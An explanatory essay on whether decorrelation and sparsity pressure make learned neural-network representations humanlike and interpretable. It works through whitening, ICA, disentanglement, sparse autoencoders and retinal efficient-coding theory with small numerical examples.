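# Does decorrelation pressure make learned representations more humanlike and legible?

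## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network processes an image or a sentence in layers, and each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers. Ordinary training often leaves this list redundant, with several numbers rising and falling together and carrying much the same information. For decades researchers have experimented with training objectives that penalise this redundancy, and with others that keep most of the numbers at zero for any one input. Horace Barlow's 1961 proposal that sensory neurons avoid redundancy partly inspired this work. If brains avoid redundancy and training makes networks avoid it too, the networks may pick out the same properties of the world that people do, and people may be able to tell what each part of a network responds to. This hope combines several claims that need separate tests.

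One element of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, illustrates the difficulty that decorrelation pressure is meant to address. The element, labelled 4e:55, fires for the faces of cats, the legs of cats and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) ruled out the explanation that it detects some subtle property cats and cars share. Synthetic images that strongly activate the element contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each clearly recognisable.

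An element like 4e:55 is a *unit*, one coordinate in a layer's list of numbers. The *representation* of a photograph is the whole pattern of activity it produces across the layer. A layer of 256 units makes a space with 256 axes, and every photograph is a point in it. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units. A *feature* is a property of the input that a unit or a direction responds to. The property need not have a name. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) uses the word more strictly, for directions whose meaning people can discern.

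A unit that responds to one recognisable concept is *monosemantic*, and one like 4e:55 is *polysemantic*. Language models have polysemantic units too, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The problem gets worse when an analyst tries to follow a computation from layer to layer. Olah and colleagues point out that a connection between two units with five meanings each could represent any of 25 relationships.

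The leading explanation for why training would produce a unit like this is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has units by letting features share units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how sharing can help. A single number stores two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), as the first minus the second. A positive value means the first feature is present, a negative value means the second is, and zero means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each feature appears independently on 5% of inputs, that happens on one input in 400. So when features are rare, one unit can store two of them with few errors, and anyone who inspects the unit finds it responding to two unrelated things.

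### Two kinds of pressure

Covariance and correlation measure how far two units repeat each other. Suppose three units produce these activities on four images:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fourth | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Unit 1 averages 3, so its deviations from average are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Unit 2 averages 2, with deviations −1, −1, 1 and 1. Multiply the deviations image by image and take the mean of the products (3, 1, 1 and 3), and the result is the covariance, 2. In general, for units $i$ and $j$ over $N$ inputs,

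$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\bigl[h_i(t)-\bar{h}_i\bigr]\,\bigl[h_j(t)-\bar{h}_j\bigr],$$

where $h_i(t)$ is the activity of unit $i$ on input number $t$ and $\bar{h}_i$ is its average. The covariance of a unit with itself is its variance, here 5 for unit 1 and 1 for unit 2. Covariance grows if a unit merely becomes louder, so correlation divides it by the square root of the product of the two variances. That gives $2/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1. Units 1 and 2 are close to duplicates.

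Units 1 and 3 have a covariance of exactly zero, so they are *decorrelated*. But they are not independent, because unit 1's value determines unit 3's. Unit 3 is 3 when unit 1 is at either extreme and 1 when unit 1 is in the middle. Covariance misses this dependence because it measures only the linear part of a relationship.

*Decorrelation pressure* is a training objective that pushes these covariances toward zero. Training adjusts a network to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and the pressure usually enters as an extra term:

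$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2 .$$

The first part measures how well the network does its task, such as naming the object in a photograph. The second adds a penalty for every pair of units that vary together, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much this penalty counts relative to the task. This version of the penalty comes from Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*. For the table above, the penalty is 4, all of it due to units 1 and 2. One reason to keep the task term is that a network could bring the penalty to zero by switching every unit off. Cogswell and colleagues introduced the penalty to make networks memorise their training examples less, not to make them more legible.

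Other versions also control the variances. Decorrelation with equal variances is called *whitening*. *From STDP to SIGReg* (2026) combines a prediction task with a penalty on any difference between the covariance matrix and the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty there acts on random projections of the activity. If such a penalty were applied directly to the three units in the table, it would come to 24, including 16 from unit 1's excess variance.

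In practice, decorrelation pressure reduces correlations. *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* (2026) reports an average absolute correlation between units of 0.197 without a penalty and 0.042 with one, in a single training run. Two other penalties in the same comparison reached similar values, 0.044 and 0.049, but accuracy on one of the tests ranged from 87% to 93% across the three. Accuracy evidently depends on how a network reaches low correlation as well as on how low it gets.

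*Sparsity pressure* asks for something else, that only a small share of units be active on any one input. The usual extra term is $\lambda\sum_i |h_i|$, the summed size of all the activities, known as an L1 penalty. It charges the same rate for the last sliver of activity as for the first, so a unit whose contribution to the task is worth less than that rate falls all the way to zero. Covariance describes pairs of units over many inputs; activation sparsity describes all the units on one input. A code can have the first property without the second, and units 1 and 3 do: they are uncorrelated, and unit 3 is never silent. (Weight sparsity is a third thing, a network in which most *connections* are zero.)

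Sparsity pressure can also be applied to a description of a network instead of the network itself. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that rewrites a trained model's activity as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 units in a small language model and rewrote its activity with 4,096 dictionary entries. Each entry has a direction in the original 512-dimensional space. For every snapshot of activity, an encoder decides which entries are active and how strongly, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the snapshot. Training on 8 billion snapshots minimised the rebuilding error plus an L1 penalty on the entries. If the layer holds its features in superposition, the hope is that each feature gets its own entry. Shi and colleagues treat the entries as candidate estimates of the model's features, since good rebuilding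 does not prove that the dictionary has found the features the model uses.

### Humanlike and legible are two properties

A representation is *humanlike* to the extent that it matches human brain responses or human judgements of similarity. Researchers measure the match to brain responses with an *encoding model*, a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from the network's activity. To collect similarity judgements, they often show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. The THINGS dataset holds 4.7 million such answers about 1,854 objects, according to *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025). For a network, researchers take the odd one out to be the picture whose representation lies farthest from the other two.

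A feature is *legible* if a person can tell what it responds to, which can also be measured. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed people images that strongly activate a feature, with heatmaps marking where it fires. Some participants then clicked on a new image where they expected the feature to fire. Others described what it represents, and the experimenters scored whether the descriptions fitted the images and agreed with one another.

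It is tempting to assume that these two properties travel together. Two thought experiments pull them apart.

**Rotation can make units impossible to name without worsening the match to the brain.** If a layer matches the brain perfectly and its units are all easy to name, a random rotation of its points about the origin can remove the second property and keep the first. In a layer with two units, for example, a cat might produce the activity (1, 0) and a car (0, 1), so the first unit detects cats and the second detects cars. The two points are 1.41 apart. A 45-degree rotation moves the cat to (0.71, 0.71) and the car to (−0.71, 0.71). They are still 1.41 apart, but the second unit now responds equally to cats and cars, much as 4e:55 does. With hundreds of units, each becomes a blend of all the old ones and nobody can name it. The rotation preserves every distance between inputs, so the odd-one-out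 answers don't change. An ordinary linear encoding model can also absorb the rotation into its weights and predict the brain as well as before. Shi and colleagues use the same 45-degree rotation to show separately that units can be polysemantic without superposition, since the two features here occupy two dimensions and don't have to share.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) carried out the rotation on 256 units from a late layer of AlexNet, trained to recognise places. It counted how many distinct concepts from a large labelled collection had a unit that detected them. After a random rotation, the count fell by 80%. The network lost no ability to classify, because later layers can reverse the rotation. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeats the test on a newer network, ResNet-50, and finds a similar drop. The drop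 disappears in a modified version without the ReLU at the layer's output, a function that acts on each unit separately and sets negative values to zero. However, that version had far fewer units that matched a concept even before the rotation. Legible axes, where they exist, seem to depend partly on operations that act on each unit separately.

Whether the rotated code still counts as humanlike depends on how we measure similarity between representations. Many standard measures ignore rotation by design. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) proposes a measure that compares the tuning of individual units, and by that measure the rotated layer would no longer match the brain's neurons.

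**A layer with one unit per category is legible but not humanlike.** Suppose a layer has one unit for cats, one for dogs and one for lorries, and each picture switches on exactly one unit. Bau and colleagues give this kind of code as their example of a fully interpretable one. But every pair of categories is the same distance apart (about 1.41), so the code gives no basis for picking the odd one out among a cat, a dog and a lorry. A random guess is right a third of the time. People predict one another's choices far better, although disagreement between them limits accuracy on the THINGS odd-one-out task to about 67%, according to *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes human knowledge as a hierarchy, in which breeds of dog sit close together and dogs and fish are farther apart but still both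 animals. The one-unit-per-category code has no hierarchy. Real networks go wrong in less uniform ways. In one image classifier that Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues examined, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits that resemble them in texture, colour or background.

Distance only approximates how people judge similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites Amos Tversky's 1977 objection that human similarity judgements are asymmetric and shift with context, which no fixed set of distances can reproduce.

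Humanlikeness and legibility can still be related in the networks people train. Colin and colleagues compared six vision models and found that features were more legible in models whose broad groupings of objects agreed with people's. They found no such link for agreement on fine visual detail.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for decorrelation and sparsity runs as follows:

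1. Brains decorrelate and sparsify natural input.
2. A network that trains under the same pressure arrives at similar features.
3. Features like the brain's are ones that people recognise.
4. The pressure costs less than it yields.

If the first two premises hold, decorrelation pressure makes networks more humanlike. If the third also holds, it makes them more legible, and the fourth is the reason this is worth doing. Whether the argument works depends largely on what "similar" means in the second premise. If it means only that inputs keep the same distances from one another, a randomly rotated code counts as similar, and the third premise has no nameable units to start from. To reach legibility, the argument also needs individual units to match, or at least directions that someone can find.

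The fourth premise concerns what some researchers call the *interpretability tax*, the performance a network loses by becoming more legible. If performance rises instead, the tax becomes an *interpretability bonus*. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, report no loss of predictive performance from whitening a layer, but their method also aligns the layer's axes with concepts chosen in advance, so the result does not isolate the effect of whitening. *SaliencyDecor* (2026) reports a bonus. A network with decorrelated features classified images more accurately, and the maps showing which parts of an image drove its decisions became cleaner. The gain was greatest under mild pressure, and larger values of $\lambda$ reduced accuracy slightly.

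A shorter argument for legibility does not involve the brain. If units are polysemantic because features share space, then removing redundancy between units should leave each unit representing one feature. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) makes this argument explicitly. It reasons that monosemantic units would have feature directions that do not overlap, and hence uncorrelated activity, and it uses a decorrelation penalty as a proxy for monosemanticity. This argument does not need the first three premises, and it does not imply that representations will be humanlike. It does need the converse to hold as well, so that units with uncorrelated activity each represent one concept.

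## Decorrelated, independent and sparse are different properties

Units can be perfectly uncorrelated even when each one responds to a blend of concepts, because the same activity can be decorrelated in infinitely many ways, and covariance doesn't distinguish between them. Requiring independence or sparsity can sometimes single out one version, as can requiring firing rates to be nonnegative.

### Whitening leaves the rotation open

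Write $x$ for the list of activities an input produces, $\bar{x}$ for its average over all inputs and $C$ for the covariance matrix. The standard whitening formula is

$$z = C^{-1/2}(x-\bar{x}).$$

With a single unit, $C$ is just the variance, and the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. With many units, $C^{-1/2}$ is the symmetric, positive matrix that gives the inverse of $C$ when multiplied by itself. Now turn the result by any rotation matrix $R$, which by definition satisfies $RR^{\top}=I$:

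$$\operatorname{Cov}(z) = C^{-1/2}\,C\,C^{-1/2} = I,$$
$$\operatorname{Cov}(Rz) = R\,I\,R^{\top} = I.$$

Rotating white data leaves it white, so a penalty on covariances has the same value for axes a person could name and for axes that mix them all together. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) also show in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* that every way of whitening the data is $C^{-1/2}$ followed by a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so no other freedom remains. A penalty that ignores the variances, like the one from Cogswell and colleagues, leaves more freedom because training can also rescale each unit.

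Suppose, for example, that one unit detects beaks and another detects feathers, with activities $b$ and $f$. Each activity is +1 for half of all images and −1 for the rest. The two agree on 80% of images, so their correlation is 0.6.

*PCA whitening* (for principal component analysis) rotates the axes to the directions along which the data vary most, then rescales them. Here the resulting units are a sum and a difference, $(b+f)/1.79$ and $(f-b)/0.89$. *ZCA whitening* (for zero-phase component analysis), the formula above, does the same and then rotates the axes back towards their original directions, which gives $1.19b-0.40f$ and $1.19f-0.40b$. Both pairs are white, but each ZCA unit has a correlation of 0.95 with its original concept, while the PCA sum has a correlation of 0.89 with both beaks and feathers.

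Kessy and colleagues prove that ZCA keeps the whitened data as close as possible to the original, in squared distance, while PCA packs as much of the original variation as possible into the first few units. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) reports that ZCA-whitened images remain recognisable to the eye, while PCA-whitened ones do not. But staying close to the original axes only helps if those axes were legible to begin with. If a layer is full of units like 4e:55, ZCA will mostly leave them as hard to interpret as before.

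### What sparsity registers and covariance misses

One example uses two independent sources, each of which is zero on 90% of inputs and equally likely to be $+\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$ on the other 10%, so each has variance 1. In the original code, each source has its own unit. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a second code, in which one unit carries $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the other $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The last column of the table gives two independent Gaussian (bell-curve) sources of the same variance for comparison.

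| | One source per unit | Turned by 45 degrees | Gaussian sources, any rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs on which a given unit is active | 10% | 18.5% | 100% |
| Summed mean absolute activity | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.60 |
| Fourth moment of each unit | 10 | 6.5 | 3 |

A decorrelation penalty measures only the first two rows, which don't change. An L1 penalty measures the summed mean absolute activity, which goes up by a third. When only one source is on, which happens on 18% of inputs, the original code uses one unit at 3.16, while the turned code uses two units at 2.24 each, or 4.47 in total. The turned code has the lower total when both sources are on (4.47 against 6.32), but that happens on only 1% of inputs. The fourth moment, the average of the activity's fourth power, is large when a unit is mostly inactive with occasional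 big values, and blending lowers it.

Like units 1 and 3 earlier, the turned units are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one reaches 4.47, the other is zero.

None of this works for Gaussian sources. The probability of a point then depends only on its distance from the origin, so the cloud of points looks the same from every angle. No statistic of the activity can identify the original axes, but the connections between the sources and the measured variables might. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) points out that if each source affects only a few measured variables, rotating the sources disrupts that pattern even when it leaves their distribution unchanged. This argument relies on weight sparsity, and activation sparsity would not help.

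### Independent component analysis

*Independent component analysis*, or ICA, is the classic method for finding the right rotation. It was originally used to separate signals that reach the sensors mixed, such as the voices of several people talking at once. The model is $x = As$, where the sources $s$ are independent and the mixing matrix $A$ is unknown. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) explains that after whitening, only a single rotation is left to find. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA looks for the rotation whose units are least Gaussian. In the table, it could do this by maximising the fourth moment.

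*Measure Transformed Independent Component Analysis* (2013) gives the standard guarantee that one can recover the mixing matrix, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. With two Gaussian sources, recovery fails because any rotation of those two produces another independent pair. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) mentions two properties that can make recovery possible without non-Gaussianity: sources can have statistics that change over time, or they can be correlated with their own past.

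Recovering sources does not guarantee axes that people can read. A word embedding represents a word as a list of a few hundred numbers, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) compared PCA-whitened and ICA versions of the same embeddings. The comparison is unusually clean because both versions are white and differ only by a rotation (or a reflection). The ICA version has one axis on which "cars" scores high and another for Italian things, and "ferrari" has large values on both and small values on most of the rest. When they ran ICA separately on embeddings from seven languages, the axes largely lined up across languages, and did so better than the PCA axes.

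*Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2022) tests people with word intruders. Musil and Mareček took the four words at one end of an axis, added a fifth from the extreme of another axis, and asked three annotators to find the odd one. The annotators found it for 42% of the ICA axis ends and 31% of the raw ones. Guessing would give 20%, and Musil and Mareček put the practical ceiling near 50%, since most axes have a meaning at only one end. They also gave similar tests to the language model GPT-3.5, this time including PCA. Out of 1,024 axis ends, GPT-3.5 found the intruder for 467 with ICA, 292 with the raw embeddings and 274 with PCA.

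The PCA figure also applies to PCA-whitened embeddings, because whitening only rescales the PCA axes and doesn't change which words rank highest on them. On this test, decorrelation alone didn't help, but the right rotation helped a great deal. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) also found ICA axes more coherent than PCA axes.

All of this assumes linear mixing, but a photograph is not a linear mixture of the scene's properties. With nonlinear mixing, even full independence does not determine the axes. If we stretch each of two independent sources separately until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate the pair, and undo the stretching, we get two new variables that are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones. But each new variable depends on both sources. Non-Gaussian sources have the same problem, because the stretching makes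 them Gaussian.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a general impossibility theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. In a *disentangled* representation, changing a single underlying factor, such as an object's colour, changes a single unit. They proved that for any model with independent factors, infinitely many others produce exactly the same data from completely scrambled factors. A method can't tell these models apart from unlabelled data alone, so it also needs correct assumptions about both the model and the data. The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, since real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit.

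To test the existing assumptions, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images with known factors. They used six methods, all of which compress an image into ten numbers, rebuild it from them, and add some pressure towards independent units. One of the six, DIP-VAE-I, penalises the covariances of the representation, which makes it a very direct test of decorrelation pressure. The penalty kept the correlations low, but the method did not separate the factors consistently better than the others. Across all six, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of training.

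### When the concepts themselves are correlated

A more basic problem with asking for independent units is that the things people have names for are not independent. Beaks and feathers, for example, occur together because birds have both.

Go back to the pair with a correlation of 0.6 and decorrelate them in sequence, a procedure known as Cholesky whitening. The beak unit stays as it is. The feather unit becomes

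$$\frac{f-0.6\,b}{0.8},$$

which is whatever feathers remain after subtracting the amount a beak would predict. A robin, with both, puts this unit at 0.5. A feather boa, with feathers and no beak, puts it at 2. So the unit that used to mean "feathers" now responds four times as strongly to a boa as to a robin, and someone looking at its favourite images would have a hard time saying what it detects. If the procedure starts with feathers instead, the beak unit suffers the same fate. ZCA shares the damage out, and the boa then scores only twice as high as the robin. No choice of rotation avoids the problem completely, because two uncorrelated units cannot equal two correlated concepts. PCA might even do better in this case, since a person could reasonably call $b+f$ "bird", but that leaves $f-b$ to explain.

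Requiring units to be independent can lose information about correlated attributes even when the training method has labels. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a linear case in which the method knows the true value of both attributes for every example. The attributes have a correlation of 0.8 and the measurements are noisy. Ordinary regression explains 91.9% of the variance in the attributes. Requiring the two units to be independent lowers that to 69.8%, and the best code that meets the requirement is ZCA whitening followed by a rescaling. Funke and colleagues propose a weaker requirement that lets the units be as correlated as the attributes are, but once one attribute is known, its unit must carry no further information about the other unit. This version also needs labels, and it explains 90.9% of the variance, even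 on test data in which the attributes are no longer correlated.

Networks trained without labels behave as the beak example would predict. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models on images with deliberately correlated pairs of factors, such as an object's size and the angle of view. Under strong correlation, the models typically had one unit that followed the two factors as they rose together and another that followed departures from that line, which is the sum and difference of PCA whitening again. The paper also scored how hard two factors are to tell apart in the code. Size and angle scored 0.38 under the strongest correlation, against a median of 0.09 for uncorrelated pairs. They scored 0.13 under the weakest correlation tested, so the amount of damage depends on the strength of the correlation.

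It is also fairly easy to repair, at least in these toy images. A linear correction fitted to 100 labelled examples reduced the 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differ in one factor often separated the factors perfectly, without labels for which factor had changed.

### Range can replace independence

Brains have no such labels and receive plenty of correlated input, yet some neurons are tuned to a single variable. One explanation is that firing rates can't be negative and firing uses energy, two constraints that ICA ignores. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) argued that together these constraints make single neurons selective for single factors, assuming the factors are independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) dropped that assumption and found the exact condition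 for this selectivity.

In their problem, a linear network turns a list of sources into non-negative activities from which a second linear step must recover the sources perfectly. Among all such codes, the optimal one minimises the average squared activity plus a penalty on the squared weights. Write $\bar{s}_j^{(i)}$ for source $j$ on input $i$ with its average subtracted, and flip its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no farther from zero than its highest. Then each neuron in the optimal code depends on at most one source if and only if

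$$\Bigl(\min_i \sum_j w_j \bar{s}_j^{(i)}\Bigr)^2+\sum_{j\neq k} w_j w_k \,\langle \bar{s}_j \bar{s}_k\rangle \;>\; \sum_j \Bigl(w_j \min_i \bar{s}_j^{(i)}\Bigr)^2$$

for every set of weights $w$ that mixes two or more sources. Angle brackets stand for the average over inputs.

A neuron that carries a signal with negative values needs a constant offset to keep its rate above zero, and this offset uses energy on every input. The first term of the formula is the squared offset of a neuron that mixes sources in the proportions $w$. The right-hand side is the sum of the squared offsets of separate neurons carrying the same signals. If two sources sometimes reach their lowest values together, a neuron that adds them needs the sum of both offsets. Mixing then wastes energy, because the square of a sum exceeds the sum of the squares. If the sources never reach their lowest values together, the mixed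 neuron needs a smaller offset and may use less energy than separate neurons. The middle term accounts for the correlations, and the strength of the weight penalty drops out.

A special case is easier to remember. If every pair of sources reaches all four corners, meaning every combination of one source's extremes with the other's, the optimal code keeps the sources apart. It does not matter how correlated they are. Two versions of the beak-and-feathers data show the condition at work, now with 1 for present and 0 for absent:

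| Beak | Feathers | All combinations occur | No beak without feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 10% | 25% |
| Yes | No | 10% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 25% |

The correlations in the two columns are almost the same, 0.6 and 0.58. When all combinations occur, a neuron that encodes feathers minus beak needs an offset of 1 to stay non-negative, and its average squared activity is 1.2, compared with 1.0 for a beak neuron and a feather neuron together. When beaks never occur without feathers, it needs no offset, and its average squared activity is 0.25, compared with 0.75 for the separate pair. So the best code separates the concepts when beaks sometimes occur without feathers and blends them, at least in part, when they never do.

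Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which deleting a single point changes the optimal code from separate to mixed, as the condition predicts. Nonlinear networks followed the same pattern more loosely. In one task, a network had to output which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in the region it lay. Removing corner combinations from the training data mixed the two variables in the hidden units, while removing the diagonal did not. Correlating the variables without removing any combinations caused much less mixing than removing corners.

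The condition also reconciles two 2019 recordings that had seemed to conflict. Both were of grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at a regular lattice of positions as an animal moves. In one experiment, rewards stayed in fixed places all day, and the cells' maps warped towards them. In the other, periods with a fixed reward location alternated with periods of random rewards, and the cells continued to encode only position. Reward and position were correlated in both experiments, but only the random periods allowed every combination of the two. In simulated networks, units likewise kept reward and position separate until every room had fixed rewards.

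The theory has two limits that matter for the beak case. First, it assumes perfect recovery of the sources, so even a combination that occurs once in a million inputs counts in full. Dorrell and colleagues show that when errors are penalized only lightly, a network can mix the sources and fail to reconstruct a corner that has a probability of 1%. Beaks without feathers may well be that rare in photographs. Second, the theory assumes that the network receives the sources already separated. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the result to sources that arrive linearly mixed. The condition for separating them then depends on how far their directions overlap in the input, and this overlap can make the network mix sources it would otherwise separate, or the reverse.

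*Convex Efficient Coding* also explains more generally why non-negativity ties a code to particular axes. If the neurons' responses differ enough from one another, any rotation that does more than reorder the neurons makes some activity negative. This fits the ResNet-50 result, in which a random rotation stopped reducing the number of nameable units once the ReLU was removed.

### How much correlation a sparse code tolerates

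An L1 penalty has no covariance term, so two correlated concepts can each keep their own unit. This is the usual reply to the beak-and-feathers objection, and it is partly right.

Suppose the two concepts are rarer, each present in 10% of images, and their correlation is still 0.6. Both then appear together in 6.4% of images, and each appears alone in 3.6%. With one unit per concept, the L1 penalty (the summed absolute activity) averages 0.200. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, so that each unit blends the two concepts, the penalty is 1.41 for every image that contains one or both concepts. These images make up 13.6% of the total, so the average is 0.192, slightly lower than with separate units. At this frequency, separate units have the lower penalty only when the correlation is below about 0.54.

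Requiring the entries to be non-negative removes the limit. The turned code contains a feathers-minus-beak unit, which goes negative for a beak on its own, and most sparse autoencoders don't allow negative entries. If a code has two non-negative entries, each scaling a direction of length 1, and the decoder adds the scaled directions, then by the triangle inequality the entries must sum to at least 1 to rebuild either concept exactly. The sum for both concepts together is the total of their separate sums. So no pair of directions can give a smaller sum than the concepts' own directions, at any correlation.

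That argument assumes the dictionary has as many entries as there are concepts. In simulations with known features, *Feature Hedging* (2025) found that full-width sparse autoencoders recovered the features despite correlations between them, while narrower ones mixed correlated features together. This happens because, with too few entries, reconstructing several features badly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one well. When one feature occurs only alongside a more general one and a single entry has to represent both, the best direction for that entry lies between the general feature and the sum of the two. A stronger L1 penalty did not fix the mixing for negatively correlated features. Nobody knows how many features a large language model has, so nobody can tell in advance whether a given dictionary is wide enough.

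## Decorrelation in the retina

The claim that brains decorrelate natural input began as a theory about the senses. The retina is a good place to test it because experimenters can control its input and record its output. Photoreceptors detect light, and a few layers later the *ganglion cells* send the result to the brain as brief electrical impulses, or spikes, along the fibres of the optic nerve. Most mammals have far more photoreceptors than optic nerve fibres, so it seems wasteful for two fibres to carry the same signal.

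### Barlow's proposal

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that sensory relays recode their messages to reduce redundancy while losing comparatively little information. If messages carry $H$ bits on average and last $T$ seconds, and the channel can carry at most $C$ bits per second, the redundancy is $1-H/(CT)$, the fraction of the capacity that goes unused. Barlow compared the recoding to a newspaper that leaves out last night's sunset because readers will assume it happened.

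In his simplified model, which has no noise, a relay can only economise on the average number of spikes, so it should give the commonest inputs the cheapest outputs. He worked through a case with two input fibres, A and B, where B hardly ever fires without A. With some illustrative frequencies, it looks like this:

| Input fibres that fire | How often | Output fibres that fire |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | Neither |
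| A and B | 12% | Y |
| A alone | 7% | X |
| B alone | 1% | X and Y |

Each input still has its own output, so the relay loses no information, and the average number of spikes drops from 0.32 to 0.21. The correlation between the two fibres drops from 0.72 to almost zero, which makes these on-off signals almost independent. But X now fires whenever A and B differ. Barlow pointed out that the response of such a fibre to either input alone wouldn't adequately describe it, and he predicted that the outputs of real relays might correspond to rather complex features. Output X closely resembles the "feathers minus beak" unit, and it appears in the paper that founded the theory.

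### Why natural images are redundant

Neighbouring points in a natural image tend to have similar brightness. People's ability to fill in missing pixels suggests that such images are 50–75% redundant. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, suspects the true figure is higher, because software can compress images tenfold or more.

For deriving a filter, it is more useful to describe an image as a sum of striped patterns, from coarse to fine. The number of stripes per degree of visual angle is the spatial frequency $f$, and the power at $f$ is the squared strength of those stripes. In natural images, power falls roughly as $1/f^2$, so stripes twice as fine have about a quarter of the power. If image statistics are the same at every position, the stripes are also the principal components of the image, and their powers are the variances along those components. Whitening an image therefore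 means making its power equal at every spatial frequency.

### Flatten the spectrum, then cut the noise

In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, Atick and Redlich (1992) argued that the retina whitens its input as much as it can while still suppressing noise. A simplified derivation shows where the two parts of their filter come from.

Let the filter multiply the strength of stripes at frequency $f$ by a gain $K(f)$. It then multiplies their power by $K(f)^2$. If the image has power $A/f^2$, the output is flat when

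$$K(f)^2\,\frac{A}{f^2} = \text{constant}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad K(f)\propto f .$$

This filter amplifies fine detail without limit, which would be fine if there were no noise. But photons arrive at random, and this adds noise with about the same power $N$ at every frequency. Signal and noise are equally strong at $f_c=\sqrt{A/N}$, and beyond that point the filter would mostly amplify noise. The standard remedy is to multiply each frequency by the signal's share of the total power, which gives the linear estimate of the image with the smallest squared error:

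$$\frac{A/f^2}{A/f^2+N}=\frac{1}{1+(f/f_c)^2}.$$

Put the two steps together and the gain is

$$K(f)\propto\frac{f}{1+(f/f_c)^2}.$$

It rises almost in proportion to frequency, peaks at $f_c$ and then falls.

A cell's *receptive field* is the patch of the image that affects its firing. Uniform light has a frequency of zero, where the gain is zero, so the positive and negative weights in the receptive field must cancel. The simplest arrangement is a positive centre with a negative surround. With a weight of 1 on the middle of three photoreceptors and −½ on each of the other two, light levels of 10, 10 and 10 produce a response of 0, while 10, 10 and 20 produce −5. The cut at high frequencies spreads the centre over several photoreceptors, which averages out some of their noise. Real ganglion cells have this centre-surround organisation, and explaining it is a large part of the theory's appeal.

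A flat spectrum does not imply the centre-surround shape, because any rotation of a white code is also white. The shape requires the further assumption that each cell applies the same symmetrical filter around its own location. Without the noise cut, the result is ZCA whitening, the form of whitening that stays closest to the original pixels.

The theory also predicts what should happen in dim light. For a fixed pattern, signal power grows with the square of the light level, but photon noise grows only in proportion to the light level. A hundredfold drop in light therefore lowers $f_c$ by a factor of ten. In arbitrary units, the gains are:

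| Spatial frequency | Bright light ($f_c=10$) | Dim light ($f_c=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 0.05 |

Between frequencies 1 and 10, the gain rises fivefold in bright light and falls fivefold in dim light. Over this range, a cell in dim light should average neighbouring points instead of comparing them, with a wider centre and little effective surround.

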